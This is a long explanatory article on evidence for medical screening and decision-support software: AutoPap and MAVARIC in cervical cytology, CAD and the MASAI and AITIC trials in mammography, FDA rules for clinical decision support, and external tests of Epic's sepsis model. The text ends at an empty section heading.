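NeoPath then lowered its request from a third of slides to a quarter. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998) that the company had asked for a smaller share than it thought AutoPap could handle because it could demonstrate superiority at 25%. The company expected to seek higher shares as the algorithms improved.

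The procedure had five steps:

1. A video microscope scans the slide at low power to map the specimen, then captures images of many small areas, or fields.
2. Software picks out the cells in each image, measures them and classifies them.
3. The results for all the fields produce one score for the slide.
4. Slides that score below a fixed cut-off, up to 25% of those processed, go into the archive as normal. No person looks at them.
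5. Cytotechnologists read the remaining slides in full, with a report showing how AutoPap ranked each one. At least 15% of all processed slides, chosen from the top of the ranking, get a second human reading.

For 10,000 slides, the old practice required 10,000 first readings and about 920 random rechecks. If AutoPap filed the full 25%, people would do 7,500 first readings and at least 1,500 second readings. Total human readings would fall by at most about 18%, while second readings would rise by more than half.

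### The trial that changed the panel's mind

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of screening the same slides. Laboratories first followed their usual practice, reading each slide once and rechecking a random 10%. They then ran the slides through AutoPap, which filed roughly the lowest-ranking quarter without a human reading, and cytotechnologists read the rest. When the two methods disagreed about the diagnosis or about whether a slide was fit to read, a separate review determined the right answer.

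This review was the reference standard. Because it dealt with disagreements, the trial could show which arm missed more abnormal slides, but not how many both missed.

The AutoPap arm was superior at finding slides with ASCUS or worse and slides with LSIL or worse. It was equivalent at recognising poor-quality slides and had better specificity. In their summary of the results, Wilbur and colleagues made no separate claim of superiority for high-grade lesions, which are the closest to cancer. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports that AutoPap caught 33% more abnormal cells, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed, and improved on false positives by 16%. Equivocal (ASCUS) slides made up more than half of all abnormal slides in ordinary practice, so they could account for much of the 33%.

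Reports of the trial's size differ. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* says that NeoPath submitted prospective data from about 31,500 slides in August 1997, while Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The larger number probably counts the slides that entered the study, and the smaller one those with usable results from both arms. If so, about a fifth of the slides dropped out, which matters if they were harder to read than the others.

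A more serious limitation was that the trial compared the promoted machine with a random recheck, although laboratories could already use AutoPap to choose slides for rechecking. Suppose 800 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and cytotechnologists miss a fifth of the abnormal slides they read. They miss 160, and a random 10% recheck recovers 16, leaving 144 undetected. Now suppose AutoPap files 20 abnormal slides that no one reads. Cytotechnologists miss 156 of the other 780, and if rechecking the top-ranked slides recovers half of those, 98 abnormal slides remain undetected, far fewer than 144. But if people read every slide and AutoPap only chooses the rechecks, they miss only 4 of the 20 slides it would have filed, and the total falls to 82.

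These numbers are invented, but the trial's design does not rule out the possibility. The trial was good evidence that AutoPap and its human readers together did better than the existing practice, but it did not establish that leaving a quarter of slides unread contributed to the improvement.

### Approval, and the limits on it

On January 28, 1998, the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. FDA approved the new use on May 5. FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998) sets out the scope:

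- AutoPap may mark no more than 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and must select at least 15% for a second human reading.
- Laboratories may use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides that they have designated "high risk".
- Trained staff must operate it under the direct supervision of a qualified supervisor or laboratory director.

High-risk slides included those from women with a previous abnormal result, HIV infection or bleeding after menopause. The approval statement contains no miss rate or other condition that would require a laboratory to go back to reading every slide.

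Extending AutoPap's use to a new type of slide required more evidence. Some laboratories were switching to liquid-based slides, for which the clinician rinses the cells into a vial and a machine deposits a thin, even layer of them on the glass. NeoPath had by then merged into TriPath Imaging, which applied in September 1999 to use AutoPap on its own liquid-based slides. TriPath had to submit more data in December 2000 and was still discussing with FDA whether to collect more or accept a restricted label. FDA eventually allowed the new slides with the same 25% and 15% limits, according to an approval record in PubAnnotation, an online collection of annotated texts.

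By 2006 AutoPap had become FocalPoint. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) describes two laboratories where the machine filed about a fifth of slides without human review. One of them, at the health plan Kaiser, reported 53 additional cases of high-grade lesions or very early cancer in one year of its own study. Many European laboratories let the machine file up to 50% of slides this way.

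The high-risk exclusion annoyed some American users, who asked why the women in most danger should get the older method if the machine improved detection. FDA was concerned that a batch full of high-risk slides would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. Users replied that the cut-off for filing was a fixed score, so other slides in the batch could not push a slide below it. They were right about filing, but a slide could still drop out of the top group that gets a second reading.

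There was still little evidence from routine use. Wilbur told Titus that the field needed a very large commercial laboratory to publish its results from a million smears read with a rival machine. Wilbur did not expect this to happen, because lawyers would ask which patients had received the wrong answer.

### The English trial

Reviewers outside the United States were not convinced either. Broadstock's review for New Zealand, *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices*, concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the new devices' sensitivity or specificity. *Cervical Screening Programs* (2005), a British review, found little rigorous primary research, and none on the latest version of AutoPap. By then, Britain's public funder of health research had commissioned its own trial.

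In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) analysed samples from 72,837 women screened in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to a paired arm, in which staff read each slide both manually and with a machine's help. The machine was either the "guided screener" version of FocalPoint or a competitor, the ThinPrep Imaging System. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so every woman in the paired arm kept the protection of a manual reading.

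The outcome was CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancer of grade 2 or 3 (the highest) in cervical tissue. Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92), and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, 0.95, was still below 1. If manual reading detects 79% of such cases, as the researchers assumed, assisted reading detects about 73%. Its specificity was 0.6% higher, which they considered clinically unimportant.

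Assisted readers screened 60% to 80% more slides a day, but this did not make screening much cheaper. The total cost per case of CIN2+ was £2,892 with the machines and £2,838 without. An earlier American model, *Economic impact of automated primary screening for cervical cancer* (1999), had predicted from clinical trial data that AutoPap would save $628 per person and add 32 days of life. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation, but said it would be worth reconsidering if the problem with sensitivity were resolved and cost-effectiveness greatly improved.

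Kitchener and colleagues judged AutoPap's original promotion to first screening much more favorably. They called its function of marking slides as needing no further review very reliable, especially for routine screening slides, and calculated that it would save money. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides this way, and those slides included only 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases that the trial detected. In a group of 10,000 women with 150 such cases, about 5 would be missed among the 2,200 unread slides, compared with 33 if the 2,200 slides were chosen at random.

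### Why two careful trials disagreed

| | American trial (1998) | MAVARIC (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | Conventional smears | Liquid-based |
| Machine | AutoPap | FocalPoint guided screener or ThinPrep Imaging System |
| What people read in the assisted arm | Whole slides, except the lowest-ranking quarter | Mainly the fields that the machine selected |
| Comparator | Routine reading with a random 10% recheck | Manual reading in the English screening programme |
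| Right answer | Review of slides on which the arms disagreed | Disease found in tissue |
| Result | Assisted arm found more abnormal slides | Assisted reading found 8% less disease |

The third row probably matters most. In 1998, AutoPap decided which slides people could skip, and people searched the others in full. The guided screener also decided which parts of a slide they would look at. According to TriPath Imaging's description, the reader checks the stored fields and searches the whole slide only if something there looks abnormal. MAVARIC's main result therefore concerned a further promotion that the American trial had not tested.

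In most of MAVARIC's misses, the machine had presented the abnormal cells and the person looking at them had passed them as normal. Staff told the researchers that the assisted work was more monotonous, and they were also working much faster. The trial can't separate any effect of monotony or speed from automation bias. Testing only the machine's choice of fields would not have revealed the problem, whatever its cause.

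Slide preparation could have influenced the result in either direction. Thin layers should help a machine, because image software handles overlapping cells poorly, but they also make slides easier for people to read. The quality of the human readers had a more predictable effect, because a machine can add little where they already miss few cases. O'Leary's institute found this with PAPNET, another competitor. The Dark Report recounts that among 5,478 smears the institute's technicians had called normal, PAPNET found six with unusual cells, and experts judged none of the six even precancerous. Pathologists told Titus that automation helped most in laboratories that had pressed their staff to hurry.

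The two trials also used different measures of success. ASCUS is a description of cells, and many women who have it have no disease that needs treatment, so a method can find more abnormal slides without finding more precancer. The ThinPrep machine had a history similar to AutoPap's. FDA's *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM* reports a sensitivity of 82.0% with the machine and 75.6% without it for slides with ASCUS or worse, but MAVARIC's unfavourable result covered this machine too.

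### A test that made the slide secondary

Nobody settled whether a person or a machine should read the smear first, because screening programmes began to test for human papillomavirus (HPV) first instead. Persistent infection with certain types of HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer, and a laboratory can detect the virus's DNA without judging how any cells look. MAVARIC had already used an HPV test to decide which women with low-grade changes needed further examination.

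In March 2014, FDA's advisers voted 13 to 0 to support using an HPV test as the first screening test, according to CAP Today's *Third cervical cancer screening paradigm may be on the way* (2014). FDA approved this use on April 24 for women aged 25 and over, according to its *COBAS HPV TEST* (2014). The test covers 14 high-risk HPV types. Davey reports that women who tested negative for all of them had an estimated 0.34% risk of serious precancer or cancer over three years, but three years of data could not establish how well the test would perform over a longer period. Other countries made the same change, including New Zealand on September 12, 2023, according to Healthify's *Cervical screening*.

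In the American trial of the HPV test, 7.8% of women were positive for one of the 12 high-risk types other than the two most dangerous. The appearance of their cells still mattered, because their estimated risk was 11.1% if the cells looked abnormal and 3.6% if they looked normal. Even the lower figure was about ten times the risk after a negative HPV test. AutoPap had saved work by filing slides from a workload that was 92% normal, but with HPV testing first, most of those slides no longer needed to be read by a human or a machine.

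## What breast screening learned from an early failure and a randomised trial

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. For every 1,000 women who attend screening, radiologists typically find four to eight cancers, so they mostly look at healthy breasts. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. In the late 1990s, American radiologists began using software that marked suspicious spots for them to look at again, but no one found a benefit in ordinary practice. In the 2020s, a large Swedish trial had more success with software that scores the whole examination and determines whether one or two radiologists read it.

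### Marks for a second look

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram for patterns associated with cancer and marks them. The FDA approved a CAD device called ImageChecker on June 26, 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the marks were to appear only after the radiologist had finished a first reading, so in theory CAD could only add to what the radiologist had already found.

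FDA (1998) announced that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The manufacturer, R2 Technology, had conducted the studies behind the approval, using more than 40,000 mammograms. FDA's advisers endorsed the device unanimously (The Gray Sheet, *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*).

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) is an early example of how evidence in favour of computer-aided detection (CAD) could mislead. Researchers collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms should have led to a recall for more tests. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%, and Burhenne concluded that it "could have potentially" reduced misses by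 that much. But this assumes that a radiologist who had overlooked a cancer would act on every correct mark.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculated that, under the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, CAD would reveal one cancer that the radiologist had missed among 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one correct mark and dismiss almost all the others.

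### Seventeen years to a clear answer

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms for Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

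Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado began using computer-aided detection (CAD). Researchers compared results before and after the change and published the comparison in 2007. The records from all 43 facilities covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom had a breast cancer diagnosis within a year of screening.

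At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 mammograms of healthy women. Biopsies increased by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the true figure could have been from about 77% to 89%. That range includes the 88% that FDA had announced, so the study could not rule out the promised benefit.

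Lehman and colleagues had enough cases to do that. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The CAD group included more than 2,500 cancers, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity was narrow, from 83.6% to 86.9%. These results are very hard to reconcile with an eight-point gain in sensitivity. The extra false alarms seen in the 2007 study were also absent, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of CAD's marks.

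Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. But automation bias is a plausible explanation. Patient Care Online describes a test in which CAD made almost no difference to how many of the marked cancers radiologists found. Of the cancers the software left unmarked, they found 37.4% without CAD and only 30.1% with it. The missing marks seem to have reassured them. The studies that counted correct marks could not have detected this effect.

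In a commentary reported by MDedge, the physician Joshua Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD. He also argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies show that it works in real use.

One randomised trial had produced more favourable results for CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial in which 31,057 women at three English centres had their mammograms read by two radiologists, by one radiologist with CAD, or, in most cases, by both methods. Among the women whose mammograms were read both ways, two radiologists detected 199 of 227 cancers and one radiologist with CAD detected 198. CAD led to slightly more recalls, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. The English trial tested whether CAD could replace a second radiologist, whereas the American studies had tested whether it improved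 on a radiologist's usual reading. The English standard may be easier to meet, because a second reader adds only about 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis cited by the Swedish trial's team.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) also tested software in place of a second reader, but only for the mammograms that the software considered less risky. The trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

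1. After a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigns it to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists without AI.
2. In the AI group, a system called Transpara, trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations, gives the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. A mammogram that scores 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist, and one that scores 10 goes to two.
4. The radiologists see the score as they read. If it is 8 or higher, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them.
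5. The radiologists clear the woman, recall her, or refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went to two radiologists as usual. This happened to 306 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting high scores to make them look harder and low scores to prevent needless recalls. This was risky given what had happened with cancers that CAD left unmarked, but the radiologists did not simply obey the software. Their instructions were to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged this way, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

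The trial team feared that using one reader might lower the detection rate, which was usually about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. They planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled, and they could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. They monitored the recall rate throughout, because a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

At the safety check, screening had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 people screened in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both. Radiologists performed 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

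The reduction was possible because the cancers were concentrated among women with high scores. The 7.2% of women in the AI group who scored 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Women who scored 8 or 9 had another 30. The remaining six were among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, so radiologists read about 5,000 of those mammograms for each cancer they found.

### Why detection alone is not enough

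Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It can lead to surgery and other treatment she did not need. No one can tell whether a particular cancer was overdiagnosed, because doctors treat it and never see what it would have done untreated.

The safety check gave some reason for concern. The AI group had 41 more cancers than the control group, and 22 of the 41 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to remain harmless. The American CAD studies had also found more in situ cancers, but no increase in invasive ones.

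MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. If the extra cancers a new method finds are all harmless, the rate of interval cancers will not fall. If the new method misses dangerous cancers the old one would have caught, the rate should rise.

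No screening method can eliminate interval cancers, since some grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. They also report that when researchers ran the same version of Transpara on old mammograms, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10. The other 55% fell in the range where MASAI removed the second reader, so that range was the right place to look for harm.

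### The results of January 2026

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. The cancer counts in this table are calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
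|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit was just below the 20% increase the team had set as its margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority, though not that AI reduces interval cancers.

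A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin by considering the number of interval cancers together with the reading workload. The choice was therefore partly a judgment about how many late diagnoses to accept in return for fewer readings. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a smaller margin, but that would have required a larger trial. Even with more than 100,000 women, the result depended on about 175 interval cancers.

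The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as a deadly one does. The AI group had about 420 cancers and the control group about 355. The groups were randomly assigned and nearly the same size, so apart from chance they should have had the same amount of disease. The 65 extra cancers must be some mixture of chance, overdiagnosis, and cancers that will be found in the control group at a later screening. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 of 355, or about 77%. That is still higher than the control group's sensitivity, but the gap would be only about half as large.

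Other results suggest that overdiagnosis is not the whole explanation. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 centimetres or spread locally (38 compared with 48), though these differences could be due to chance. A European expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because they were mostly small, invasive and confined to the breast. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small and invasive. Results from the next screening rounds would be better evidence, because cancers that were merely found early should then be missing from the AI group.

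### What the trial promoted

In MASAI, the classifier became primary only in deciding how much human attention each mammogram would get. It removed the second reader for 92% of mammograms in the AI group. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologist could also use information the software did not have. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

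The trial tested the score, the marks and the removal of the second reader together against two radiologists working without AI, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Two radiologists reading every mammogram with the software's help might have found still more cancers. AutoPap's trial on cervical smears left the same question open.

The result also may not apply in other settings, because all the reading took place at one centre, with one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The team allowed only those with more than two years of experience to read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too heavily on the software once studies have shown it to be safe.

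The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the software has changed since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Testing the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have shown a clear improvement, although it was no better at recognising the ones they had missed. The MASAI team plans to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them. Those tests will check the scores, but they can't show how radiologists would respond to them.

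Some screening programmes were using AI before MASAI's final results came out. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review from December 2025, reports that with AI, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same. Neither comparison was randomised, and the higher detection is ambiguous in the same way as in MASAI.

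A programme can also use AI in other roles, with different effects on workload. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study) tested AI as an additional reader after the usual ones. This found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers also modelled using AI as the second reader for some of the mammograms, which would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found.

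### Letting the software clear mammograms alone

If nobody in the MASAI trial had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists in the AI group would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found at the safety check.

The Spanish AITIC trial tested a version of this idea on 31,301 women in Córdoba. Every examination went through two strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical. In one, two radiologists read the examination, as is standard. In the other, the software cleared low-risk examinations without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

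The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Because of this 14.8% relative increase, the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls.

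The two strategies together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy alone found 54 of these and the standard strategy alone found 24. The software had labelled 11 of those 24 as low risk, roughly one for every 1,900 examinations it labelled that way. These 11 women were diagnosed only because radiologists also read every examination in the usual way.

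Nine of the 11 had been examined with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays, although fewer than half of the women in the trial had this examination. The AI strategy improved detection only with ordinary digital mammograms. On this evidence, a programme that wanted the software to clear examinations alone would have a better case for starting with ordinary mammograms and leaving tomosynthesis to radiologists.

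Every woman had both kinds of reading, which protected her but means the trial can't compare the two strategies on interval cancers, because any that appear later will be ones that both strategies missed. To make that comparison, researchers would have to randomise women between the strategies and, in the AI group, accept the software's clearance without a radiologist checking it. The AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10.1% more invasive ones, so overdiagnosis is at least as much of a concern as in MASAI.

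## How US law separates software that advises a doctor from software that decides

The FDA regulated AutoPap and ImageChecker as medical devices, so their makers needed its permission to sell them. Much of the software in American hospitals needs no such permission. It warns about drug interactions, reminds doctors when a patient is due for a test, or suggests a treatment. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed many of these programs from the legal definition of a device. To be exempt, a program must let doctors check its advice, and its maker must not intend them to rely mainly on it.

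### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
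3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

The type of input alone can make software a device. Under FDA's guide to the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. So is any software that analyses an X-ray, a cervical smear or a photograph of the eye, even if a doctor makes the final decision. How much a doctor relies on a program therefore affects its legal status only when the program works from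 information such as diagnoses, symptoms and test results. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth criterion, on review, by explaining in plain language who should use the software, which inputs it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. FDA also recommends that the output show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

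Two of FDA's examples show that this disclosure can determine whether a program is a device. Both programs rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. FDA did not base the distinction on how often the top-ranked treatment is the best one.

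The statute also refers to how much the maker intends doctors to rely on the software, which may differ from how much they do. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the review criterion. But at a town hall in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such testing should show. A useful test would give doctors some wrong advice in simulated cases and count how often they followed it, but a maker can claim the exemption without running one.

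Under the Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw the exemption from a particular kind of software, after notice and comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone must first gather evidence of that risk, and the exemption frees makers from the reporting duties that would help supply it.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA first issued final guidance interpreting the criteria in September 2022. It published a new version on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment, and reissued it on January 29. The four criteria are in the statute, so they stayed the same. The guidance is not legally binding. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

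| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | The software is a device | It is still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | The software is a device | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
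| Advice for time-critical decisions | Fails the recommendation criterion | Fails the review criterion |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the recommendation criterion | Discussed under the review criterion |

The law firm Covington points out that the old rule on single recommendations seemed to require a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The rule probably also protected patients less than it appeared to, because a doctor who always takes the first item on a ranked list is in effect following a single recommendation.

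In FDA's text, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, which covers recommendations, but FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, therefore overstates the change when it describes such software as now potentially exempt. Because the rules still apply, FDA can start enforcing them if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA has not explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. In practice, the developer makes that judgment first, and if it is wrong, the software will leave out alternatives that the doctor should have considered.

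FDA remains strict about urgent decisions because they leave a doctor little time to examine the reasons for a recommendation. It will not enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate the same program if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. Officials said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction is too urgent for a doctor to review, so the boundary is still unclear.

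Putting urgency under the review criterion limits the new leniency, although Gonzalez and Newberger thought it made no practical difference, because urgent software already counted as a device. The leniency excuses a program only for failing the recommendation criterion. A program for urgent decisions now fails the review criterion too, so it can't benefit.

The January 6 text still indicated in at least one place that software for time-critical decisions fails the recommendation criterion, which was left over from the old approach. National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight. FDA deleted the reference in the January 29 version and called the change a minor correction.

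FDA cites only a 2004 conference paper from an aerospace institute to support its concern about automation bias, and Cooley complains that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones. Better medical evidence was available, including the mammography test in which missing CAD marks seemed to reassure radiologists. That result also suggests that automation bias occurs outside emergencies, so a rule that is strict mainly about urgent decisions will leave some of the risk.

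The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a maker might describe. At the town hall, FDA said that software built on an LLM can qualify if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its advice. An LLM can write a convincing reason for almost any recommendation, and that reason may have little to do with how the model arrived at the recommendation. A doctor would do better to check the guideline or study the model cites. Covington notes that the guidance leaves open how FDA will treat AI-generated prescription renewals, which Utah allows under a waiver of state rules.

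### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built the Epic Sepsis Model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from the record. The model produces a new risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Staff then decide whether to test or treat the patient, so formally the model only advises them.

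According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, about 7%. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%.

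The model sent alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and the model caught less than twice that share. It was even less useful as an adviser, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

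In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons why Epic's results were so much better. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and this would look like a successful prediction. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

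Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic had not made an error in its analysis and said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install an early warning system, since an alert has little value after a doctor has started treatment.

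Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. The first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A nine-hospital study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

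### The second sepsis model

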